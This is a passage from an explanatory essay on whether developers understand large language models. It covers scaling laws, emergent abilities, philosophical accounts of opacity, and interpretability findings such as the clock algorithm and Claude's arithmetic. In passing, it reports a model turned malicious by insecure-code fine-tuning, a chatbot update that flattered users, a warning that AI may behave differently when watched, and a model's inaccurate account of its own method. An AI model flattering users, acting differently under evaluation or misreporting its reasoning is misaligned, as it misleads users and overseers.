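Developers shape much of a model's behaviour in these later stages of training, where forecasts are weaker. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in ability once training is finished.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

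An ability is hardest to forecast when smaller models do not show it at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the 175-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

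Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from how researchers score models' answers. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with probability *p*, and errors in different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
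|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Each model in the table gets about one more digit right than the one before. If only perfect answers earn credit, scores barely change across the first three models and then jump. On a test of only 100 questions, the first two would probably score zero and appear unable to add.

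Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in real answers are not independent, but they found the same pattern in GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

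Wei and colleagues had already called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because sudden improvement also occurs in tasks where the model chooses between a few options. Scoring can also mislead in these tasks, because a model may give the right option more probability than before and still choose wrongly if a wrong option has gained even more. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast.

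Yet some jumps remain when researchers remove the all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two broad tests of knowledge by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount. That probability still improved markedly only once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would fall below the statistic's threshold for a jump, although most people would call the last step one.

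Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate, because someone who asks for the total of an invoice has no use for an answer with nine of its ten digits correct. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task, not only on the mathematics of the score.

The mirage argument mostly supports the view that developers understand their systems. If a smooth quantity lies behind a jump, a developer who tracks that quantity can predict the jump. For example, anyone can predict from the table that a rise from 80% to 90% accuracy per digit will more than triple the number of perfect answers. But the developer has to know which quantity to track, and nobody was tracking malice in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

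Even an excellent forecast does not explain the underlying mechanism, just as astronomers' epicycles predicted where planets would appear without explaining why they moved. A scaling law also predicts only an average over a vast amount of text, and no one, including OpenAI, can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model will flatter its users.

### Steam engines and drugs

Defenders of the developers reply that it is normal for a new technology to lack a theory, and they often cite the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Around 1770 John Smeaton built an engine for experiments, varied its parts and settings, and drew up tables of the best proportions. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of an engine's greatest possible efficiency until 1824, and physicists established modern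 thermodynamics only around 1850.

Scaling laws resemble Smeaton's tables. Companies had relied on them for years before *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gave the first theory that predicts how fast a language model's loss falls with more training text. The theory uses two properties of the text. The correlation between two words weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^−β. Knowing the preceding *n* words also makes the next word easier to predict, but with diminishing returns, so the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks as *n*^−γ.

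With *P* tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√*P*, so a model can learn to use only correlations stronger than this. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as *P*^(1/2β). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty shows that the avoidable loss falls as *P*^(−γ/2β). If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, for example, a hundred times more text would let the model use ten times as much context and would halve the avoidable loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents in a collection of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles, and the predictions closely matched the results of training small models on each. The theory applies only when data is the limiting factor, but it is the kind of progress one would expect from the steam-engine comparison.

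The comparison fails because Newcomen and the developers of language models lack different kinds of knowledge. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but he knew what every valve and piston in his engine was for, because he had put it there for that purpose. The developer of a language model is in nearly the opposite position, with a well-tested rule for how performance improves but no account of what the model's parts are and what each does. A theory like Cagnetta's will not provide that account, since it treats the network almost entirely as a whole.

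Steam power also shows the danger of using a machine before understanding how it fails. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion aboard the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. But engineers could make boilers safer without a complete theory. In 1852 the United States Congress required steamboat boilers to pass a test above their working pressure. Inspectors could run this test because everyone knew which quantity made boilers burst. Nobody has identified a comparable single quantity for language models.

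Drugs are a closer match, because a drug's makers may not know how it works at all. Besides aspirin, general anaesthetics are an example. Surgeons have used them since the 1840s, and researchers still debate how they work. Regulators approve a drug when trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, even if its mechanism is unknown. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, examines the suggestion that medical AI should meet standards of evidence modelled on those for moving a new treatment from the laboratory to patients.

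The comparison with drugs works best for an AI system with one narrow job, such as finding tumours in X-rays, because researchers can test it on patients much as they test a drug. It works less well for a chatbot. A pill sold ten years after its trial contains the same molecule, whereas OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT within days when its April 2025 update went wrong. Doctors prescribe a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, while people ask a chatbot for anything they like. A drug also cannot detect that it is being tested, but Henry reports Shoshany's warning that an AI system may do so and behave differently while people are watching. Henry considers this the strongest part of Shoshany's argument.

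Thalidomide shows the danger of giving a drug to patients who differ from the people it was tested on. A German company began selling it in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative. Doctors gave it to pregnant women, for whom nobody had properly tested it, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Researchers didn't identify the protein through which it causes them until 2010. Either knowing this mechanism or properly testing the drug for use in pregnancy would have warned doctors.

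### Trusting a system without opening it

Philosophers have developed a more careful argument for relying on a process that nobody can follow. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) is mainly about computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for a person to check. It begins with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. In the paper's version, a process can be opaque because the person has no access to some of the steps, or because there are too many to check in the time available. The developer of a language model has access to every step but cannot check them all.

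Durán and Formanek deny that people must check every step before they can justifiably believe the result. They draw on process reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Their own account, computational reliabilism, gives four grounds for thinking a computation reliable:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program does its mathematics correctly and that the results agree with measurements
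- robustness analysis, which means checking that the results survive reasonable changes in the assumptions
- a record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts who know the subject

None of these requires an account of what each part of the program does. The crash statistics that the robotaxi company Waymo publishes are evidence of the third kind. Scientists have long trusted instruments this way, and people used microscopes successfully without mastering the theory of optics.

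Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply the idea to a hard case. Astronomers make pictures of black holes by combining signals from radio telescopes around the world, but the signals are so sparse that many different pictures fit them. Trained networks could help with the growing backlog of data. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can rely on such networks without examining how they work internally, if the surrounding checks are good enough. The training examples should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any bias their choices introduce and first try the method on objects they have already studied in other ways. Doboszewski and Elder would not trust a discovery that rested mainly on a trained network, with no independent evidence and no argument for the network's reliability.

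They also describe a failure that shows why the conditions matter. Researchers trained a network on about a million simulated galaxies, and it learned to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. But it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and a network trained on the second program's galaxies also failed on the first's. Differences between the two programs may be the cause, but because the networks are opaque, it is hard to tell which features they had learned to use.

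Good test results are weak evidence of how a system will perform in situations unlike the tests. A system might handle ordinary cases correctly 99% of the time and unusual ones 50% of the time. It would score 98.5% on a test with 1% unusual cases, but the same system would be right only 84.3% of the time in use if 30% of the cases it met were unusual. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* raises this as a problem for reliabilism itself. An AI system is typically reliable over a substantial range of inputs and unreliable over all possible inputs, so whether a user is justified in believing its answer depends on the range over which reliability is measured.

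The user also has to know whether a new case falls inside that range, and knowing the mechanism helps. An engineer who knows that time-to-collision assumes constant speeds can expect trouble when the car in front brakes hard, even before anyone has tested that case. Someone with only a record of successful tests has to guess which new situations resemble the old ones. That guess can be a good one in black hole imaging, where specialists control the network's inputs and have other methods to compare it with. OpenAI, by contrast, could not check every kind of conversation that hundreds of millions of people would have with GPT-4o.

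Reliabilism therefore gives a sound reason for using some systems that nobody fully understands, but it does not show that their developers understand them. Durán and Formanek accept that the process is opaque and argue that people can trust its results anyway.

### Whether the mystery is a sales pitch

Some critics think that describing AI as mysterious serves the companies that make it. In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford argue that people present deep learning as so accurate that it can detect things about a person that other people cannot, and also as so strange that nobody can explain how. The claim of accuracy advertises the product, and it is hard to hold a company responsible for something that even experts find magical. One of their examples is a study that claimed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

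Companies also create some of the opacity by keeping details of their systems secret. Doboszewski and Elder cite the researcher Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity, which are complexity, users' lack of technical knowledge, and secrecy. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The company that owns COMPAS keeps its workings secret, although its documentation suggests that the program is not especially complex. OpenAI explained how predictable GPT-4's training had been, but in the same report it withheld the model's size, design, training data and the amount of computation used, citing competition and safety.

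Not everyone who says that these systems are poorly understood has a commercial motive for saying so. Cagnetta and colleagues, who work at universities in Italy, Switzerland and the United States, write that the mechanisms by which language models learn "are not understood", in a paper that explains one part of them. Tommi Jaakkola of MIT made a similar point about large networks in 2017, well before ChatGPT. Academics have their own interests, since an unsolved problem helps to justify a research grant, but they don't profit when a chatbot seems magical. Campolo and Crawford themselves accept that little theory explains why deep learning works so well, though they object to the conclusions people draw from this.

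Their complaint about responsibility holds even if developers really do not understand their systems. A bank that cannot explain why its software refused a loan still chose to use that software, and a company that releases a model it cannot fully predict has decided to take that risk on behalf of its users.

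## What it means to understand a trained system

Henry says that anyone who holds a language model's parameters can look inside it, and Amodei says that nobody knows how it works. Both can be right, because Henry is talking about access to the calculations and Amodei about the reasons for an answer. The philosopher Greif warns in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people who worry about opacity do not always have the same problems in mind. Some treat it as a property of an AI system, and others as a limit on what people are in a position to know about it. Philosophers of science have been separating these meanings for about twenty years, first for computer simulations and then for neural networks.

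### Opaque to whom

Discussions usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity, which Durán and Formanek adapt. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if, at a given time, the person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", roughly, everything that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all.

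On this definition, a car's software can be opaque to its driver but not to its engineers, and it can become clear to someone over time. The definition is also very strict, since a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element. Humphreys says in a footnote that readers who want a notion of partial opacity can define one. He also leaves open which elements are relevant. For example, mathematicians may disagree about whether a step in a proof is part of the justification or too trivial to count.

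Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", in which it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature. This is partly because the tape would be so long, and partly because the reader needs the concept of temperature, which no single line of the tape contains. An engineer with a complete record of a language model's arithmetic has the same difficulty, and usually does not know which concepts to look for.

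Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity affect different people. Secrecy affects everyone outside the company, and lack of technical training affects people who cannot read the code. Only the scale and form of the model affect its developers. Müller makes a similar division. He calls opacity "shallow" when a bank tells a customer that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not possibly know. Amodei's complaint is about standard opacity. He cannot think that the opacity of language models is deep, because he expects interpretability research to remove much of it within ten years.

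Wood and Rebera (2026) are more pessimistic in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They think virtually every system trained on a large dataset is opaque both in practice, because it has too many weights for anyone to inspect, and in principle, because no user or developer is in a position to understand it. But two of their reasons for opacity in principle don't show that understanding is impossible. One is that nobody may yet have worked out the mathematics involved, which research could change. The other is that the system formed part of its own program without a person overseeing the process, but people can still study the finished program.

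### The algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what skilled people can know about a program. She separates three kinds of knowledge:

- functional transparency, which means knowing the algorithm, or the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs
- structural transparency, which means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm
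- run transparency, which means knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data

People can have one kind of understanding without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map distant galaxies, used two standard software packages to calculate the same quantities. They knew what both packages were supposed to compute, but when they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics, so a correct algorithm in correct code can still give a wrong result.

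Trained networks mostly lack functional transparency. Developers know the learning algorithm, which may take only a few lines to write down, but they don't know the rule that the network has learned. In a small network, a patient person can follow every neuron's response to a photograph and correctly predict the output "dog" without finding out why those responses pick out dogs.

Creel also criticises a popular test proposed by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which a model is transparent if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A program might have thousands of paths too long to follow and one very short path, on which a bad input immediately produces an error message. Tracing the short path would reveal little about the program. Nor can anyone trace a path for every possible input, because there are infinitely many. Creel argues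 that people need to know how the parts work together, so that they can tell how the system will treat inputs they have not tried.

Partial knowledge can still be useful. The tool LIME fits a simple formula to a network's decisions on cases close to the one in question. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the most important factors. A doctor can question this list, and Creel counts it as a gain in functional transparency for that one decision. However, the list comes from LIME's formula rather than the network's own workings, so an engineer looking for a fault in the network would learn much less from it.

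### What a network learned and how it learned it

Doboszewski and Elder compare two other distinctions that philosophers have drawn specifically for neural networks. Florian Boge separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it learns. Anders Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts cannot say why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameter values.

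Knowing what a network has learned can matter a great deal even to someone who does not care how the network learned it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Its test results could be excellent, but a doctor would still want to know what information it used before trusting it with a patient.

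The braking neuron is the opposite case, because anyone can read the finished system but its history is harder to recover. It trained first on the close car and then on the distant one, which gave a distance weight of −0.119 and a speed weight of 0.072. In the opposite order, the same two examples give weights of −0.094 and 0.087, and the threshold for braking rises from about 0.6 seconds to about 0.9. Only the second neuron brakes for a car 15 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second, which would hit in 0.75 seconds. Someone with only the three final numbers can see exactly what each neuron will do, but not that the order of the examples made the difference. Longer training would remove most of this difference for a single neuron, but not necessarily for a large network.

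Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask why training is hard to understand even for people who have the code, the data and every setting. They compare training to natural systems that change step by step, such as the atmosphere. A meteorologist never has exact measurements of today's weather or a perfect model of how it will change, but the developer of a network has the equivalent of both. They find three sources of difficulty that remain even so.

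Developers draw a network's starting weights at random from a probability distribution that they choose. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a single setting determined whether a network learned its task at all. In another, the choice of distribution changed the error on test data by up to 12%.

Another is feedback among the weights. Even in the braking neuron, the correction to the speed weight depended on the distance weight and the bias, because they affected the error. In a large network, each correction can depend on all the other weights, which are also changing. Researchers have not found a usable formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network change during training, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, which carries the usual risks of statistical error.

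The last is sensitivity to the training data. Networks can learn faster or perform better when trained on easy examples before hard ones. In one case that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers altered one training image in a way no person could see, and the trained system's answers changed on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be impossible to remove, because these properties are part of how networks learn. Their evidence supports this better for the fine detail of training than for its overall results. The altered image comes from work on deliberate attacks, so it shows how much one image *can* matter, not how much a typical one does. The experiments on starting weights, from 2010 and 2015, helped developers choose better ones. Scaling laws predict the loss of large models well, even though those models start from random weights. Similarly, weather forecasters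 cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they know that July will be warmer than January. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that describing training at a coarser level may be a promising way to study it.

They also use a modest standard they call pragmatic understanding, an idea from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. A person has it if they can predict the general character of a result without doing the exact calculation, and can intervene to get the result they want. By this standard, a developer could understand a training method without being able to explain any single weight.

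### Six questions to ask of any system

These distinctions reduce to six questions about a system and the people who made it:

- Can they state how they produced it?
- Can they trace one output back through the steps that led to it?
- Can they say what its parts represent?
- Can they predict how it will behave on new inputs?
- Can they say why training gave this result and not another?
- Can they change it and foresee the effect?

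Ratti requires only that one or more scientists can trace how a method works, so no single person has to answer all six questions. He treats people's control over the method as a matter of degree.

Many claims on both sides answer only one or two of these questions. Henry's point about recording every neuron concerns tracing outputs. Scaling laws predict behaviour, but only on average. Amodei says developers cannot tell what most parts of a model represent or explain why it gave a particular answer. Mallen's remark that AI developers have less power to design particular behaviours concerns changing a system.

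The table gives short answers for three systems: a simple spam filter, a chess program with a hand-written scoring formula, and a large language model.

| Can the makers... | Spam filter | Chess program | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| state how they produced it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody has read all the data |
| trace one output? | Yes | Yes, with a computer's help | The arithmetic, yes; the reasons, rarely |
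| say what its parts represent? | Yes | Yes | Only some of them |
| predict its behaviour on new inputs? | Yes, for any given message | In part | Average error well, particular answers less well |
| say why training gave this result? | Mostly | It had no training | Only in outline |
| change it with a foreseen effect? | Yes, for a message's score | Yes, for a position's score | Often the intended effect, but not the side effects |

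The spam filter uses logistic regression, the same method as the braking neuron but with more inputs. *Machine Learning Techniques in Spam Filtering* explains that developers commonly turn each message into a list of counts for certain words. Suppose training gives "winner" a weight of 2.5, "free" 1.2 and "meeting" −1.8, with a bias of −2. A message containing "winner" once and "free" twice scores 2.5 + 2.4 − 2 = 2.9, which the sigmoid turns into a 95% probability of spam. If the sender adds "meeting" twice, the score falls to −0.7 and the probability to 33%, so the filter lets the message through.

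A spam filter with 50,000 words is too big for anyone to keep in mind, but each word still contributes separately to a message's total score, so raising the weight of "free" cannot affect a message that does not contain it. But the developer cannot predict what share of next month's spam the filter will catch, because that depends on what spammers write.

The filter's makers can also explain most of what training did. In the simplest version of the method, training ends when the slopes of the loss for each weight add up to zero over all the training messages. For the word "free", this gives:

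sum of (*p* − *y*) × *n* = 0

Here *p* is the filter's probability that a message is spam, *y* is 1 if it is spam and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of times "free" occurs in it. If "free" occurs 1,000 times in the training messages, 800 of them in spam, then *p* × *n* must also add up to 800 across those messages. Each word has a condition like this, and together they normally determine all the weights. The answer in the table is only "mostly" because some words tend to occur together. If "lottery" and "winner" nearly always do, training could divide the weight between them in many ways with almost the same results, so the weight of either word alone means little.

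**The chess program.** In the traditional design, the program considers each legal move, each reply to it, each reply to that, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the positions it has reached with a formula in which a pawn might count 1, a knight 3 and a rook 5, with small bonuses for things like a well-protected king. It assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them. If one move allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −1, the program values it at −1, because the opponent will choose the second reply. It would prefer a move whose replies lead to 0 and +1, which it values at 0. (The strongest chess programs now use a trained network to score positions.)

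If each position has 30 legal moves, a chess program looking six moves ahead has 30^6, or 729 million, sequences to consider. It can safely skip many of them, but no person could check them all. However, the program can print the sequence it predicts, which a chess player can read as a reason for the move, and every term in its scoring formula has a name.

Predicting what the program will do is harder. The programmers know that it will never make an illegal move, and that it will find a forced checkmate within the depth it searches completely, but in a new position they usually have to run it to learn which move it will choose. They can calculate exactly how a bigger bonus for a protected king changes the score of a position, but to find out whether it makes the program stronger, they have the new version play thousands of games against the old one. Since the program had no training, the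 nearest equivalent of the fifth question is why its formula has these values. Programmers chose them from their knowledge of chess or adjusted them after test games.

The developers of a language model have its training code, settings and data, so they can describe how they produced it. They have not read all the data. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion words and pieces of words, which would take about 95,000 years to read at five a second, day and night. Developers can rarely explain why the model's arithmetic produced a particular answer, because interpretability researchers have only identified what some of its internal parts represent.

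Developers can roughly explain some results of training, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, but they can't yet explain why training on insecure code made a model malicious. Both cases show why changes are risky, because the developers got much of what they had trained for along with behaviour they had not intended. The spam filter's developer can rule out side effects on messages without the word "free", but a language model's developer has no comparable way to limit the effects of a change.

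### What "fully" would require

Shoshany answered on the slide that no one *fully* understands models such as GPT and Claude. If full understanding means answering yes to all six questions for every possible input, hardly any complex machine would be fully understood.

Even very simple programs can fail. The two-line braking rule, as written, brakes when the car ahead is pulling away, because the closing speed is then negative and therefore less than 2. Other programs are unpredictable even though they contain no mistakes. Stein and Raidl mention a formula that biologists have used for animal populations, in which the next value of *x* is 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.51, ten steps give 0.530. Starting from 0.52, they give 0.996. The formula is easy to understand, but almost nobody could guess these results without doing the calculation. Prediction also has a general limit. Alan Turing proved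 in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, although engineers can often prove this for a particular program.

Large hand-written programs can also be hard for their developers to understand. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who writes that climate modelers do not always fully understand why their models succeed or fail. One cause, which Creel discusses, is that programmers add patches with no basis in theory to make the parts of a model work together. Even when programmers understand a program perfectly, a stray cosmic ray can change its result by disturbing the hardware it runs on.

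Nobody, therefore, fully understands a large language model, but the same is true of a climate model and probably of an airliner. People do not usually demand full understanding. Müller observes that they want decisions justified only to some extent, and more so in a court of law than in everyday life. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan has reason to care what the model's parts represent, while a user who wants help with a birthday poem has little.

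The developers of a large language model can describe how they produced it and repeat any of its calculations. But for most of its behaviour, they cannot say what the parts involved represent or why training produced that behaviour rather than another. They therefore depend heavily on testing to learn how the model will act in new situations and what else will change when they modify it.

Chess programmers depend on testing too, but they can explain a program's mistakes more fully than anyone could explain the antifreeze muffins. If a program that searches six moves ahead loses its queen on the seventh, they can find the line it examined and see where the search stopped. They can then make it search further in similar positions.

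## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers have explained at least one trained network about as fully as a programmer can explain why a chess program lost its queen. That network only adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Explanations of large language models are much less complete. Since October 2026, researchers have also been arguing about whether such a model can be understood by examining one neuron at a time.

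### A network that adds like a clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and colleagues analysed a small network. It is a transformer, the design behind large language models, but has only one layer. Its task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so for 100 and 50 it should answer 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got these right but failed on most of the others, which means it had memorised the training pairs. It began to answer the other pairs correctly only after thousands more rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

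Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by treating each number as a turn of a clock hand, a method nobody had given it. This suits the task because the answers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is a turn of 30°. To add 8 and 7, turn the hand by 240° and then by 210°. The total is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3. The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each one, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry, in which *a* and *b* are the numbers and *w* is the angle for one unit:

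cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 8 and 7 these come to 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest. But on the 12-hour clock the neighbouring hours score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 positions a neighbour would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network solves this problem by running several clocks whose hands move at different speeds and adding up the scores. The table adds a second hand that turns 150° for each hour:

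| Candidate answer to 8 + 7 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No wrong answer now scores above 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had settled on five speeds.

The researchers checked this account against the network's weights and behaviour. The weights that take in the numbers formed sine and cosine waves at a few frequencies, as did the weights that produce the final scores. Most of the neurons in between closely followed the predicted formula, each at a single frequency. The most convincing test was removing parts of the score calculation. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except those five, it did better, so the parts they had not explained were not helping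 the network add.

They also tracked the five speeds during training and found that the clock method had been forming gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. This is a clear case of gradual change underlying a sudden jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues proposed for language models. But Nanda and colleagues could identify what was changing only after analyzing the inner workings of the finished network.

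The explanation does not apply to every network that learns modular addition. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that networks of a slightly different design often average the positions of two clock hands instead of adding the angles. Both methods give the right answers, so a developer could not tell from the answers alone which one a network had learned. Researchers could also recognise the mathematical theory of modular addition in the weights, but no such theory exists for summarising a contract or comforting a friend.

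### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Language models can also add, although their developers train them mainly to predict text. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers short prompts, including one that asked for 36 + 59.

The model's own neurons seemed too hard to interpret, so the team traced the calculation through a substitute network trained to imitate them. The substitute used 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. To find out what a feature represents, the team looked at the texts that activated it. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the most important contributions as a diagram. They then tested parts of the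 diagram by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other handled only the last digits. It contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95, and the estimate can be rough because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to anything between 90 and 100.

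The last-digit feature was active in written sums and also at a point in a list of academic references where the model could work out the year of publication by adding a journal's volume number to the year before the journal began. A developer who saw only the correct answers would have no reason to suspect that the two tasks share a component.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and it is the usual explanation in the texts that language models are trained on, but the researchers found no sign of it when they traced the model's calculations. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of what it did. The same caution applies to a model's chain of thought, which can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but may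 leave out calculations that matter.

The team said its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even the successful diagrams covered only a fraction of the model's computation, and understanding one took a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Each diagram also explains only one answer, so the diagram for 36 + 59 does not show what the model does with 3,612 + 5,987. The account of the clock network, by contrast, covers all 12,769 pairs.

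By late 2026 researchers could trace some answers without a substitute network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off language models' own neurons to study how the models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across a network and still be readable. Until recently most interpretability researchers had given up on reading individual neurons, largely because of cases like one in an old image-recognition model.

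### Cats, cars and superposition

Google's Inception v1, a network from 2014, sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to interpret, because knowing that one is active does not show which of those things activated it.

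The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) illustrates it with two neurons that store five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". In a version with simple numbers, the activity of the two neurons is a point on a graph, with one neuron on each axis, and each concept has its own direction from the centre. The five directions are evenly spaced, 72° apart, with "dog" at 0°, "apple" at 72° and "heart" at 144°.

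To check whether a concept is present, a later neuron can measure how far the network's activity points in that concept's direction. For activity of strength 1, this reading is the cosine of the angle between the two. When only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and −0.81 for "heart". The 0.31 is a false signal, but a bias that filters out weak readings will remove it. When "dog" and "heart" are both present, their readings partly cancel and fall to 0.19 each, while the two false signals for "apple" add up to 0.62, so the network would detect an apple instead of a dog and a heart.

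The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs. A network with thousands of neurons instead of two has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so false signals are much weaker. But someone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond strongly to dogs and weakly to apples, and would find no connection between them.

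### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

If superposition is correct, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read them. From 2023 their main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on recordings of the first. It takes a list of neuron activations, *x*, and converts it into a much longer list of features, *h*, nearly all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features. Training reduces this loss:

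loss = (difference between *x* and the rebuilt *x*)² + *λ* × (sum of all the features in *h*)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using features. The developer chooses *λ* to set the balance between them. Suppose a concept appears in the recordings as a pattern of strength 1. A single feature pointing in the pattern's direction can represent it with a penalty of *λ*. Two features at right angles to each other could represent the same pattern with a strength of 0.71 each, but the penalty would be 1.41*λ*. Training therefore tends to give a common pattern its own feature.

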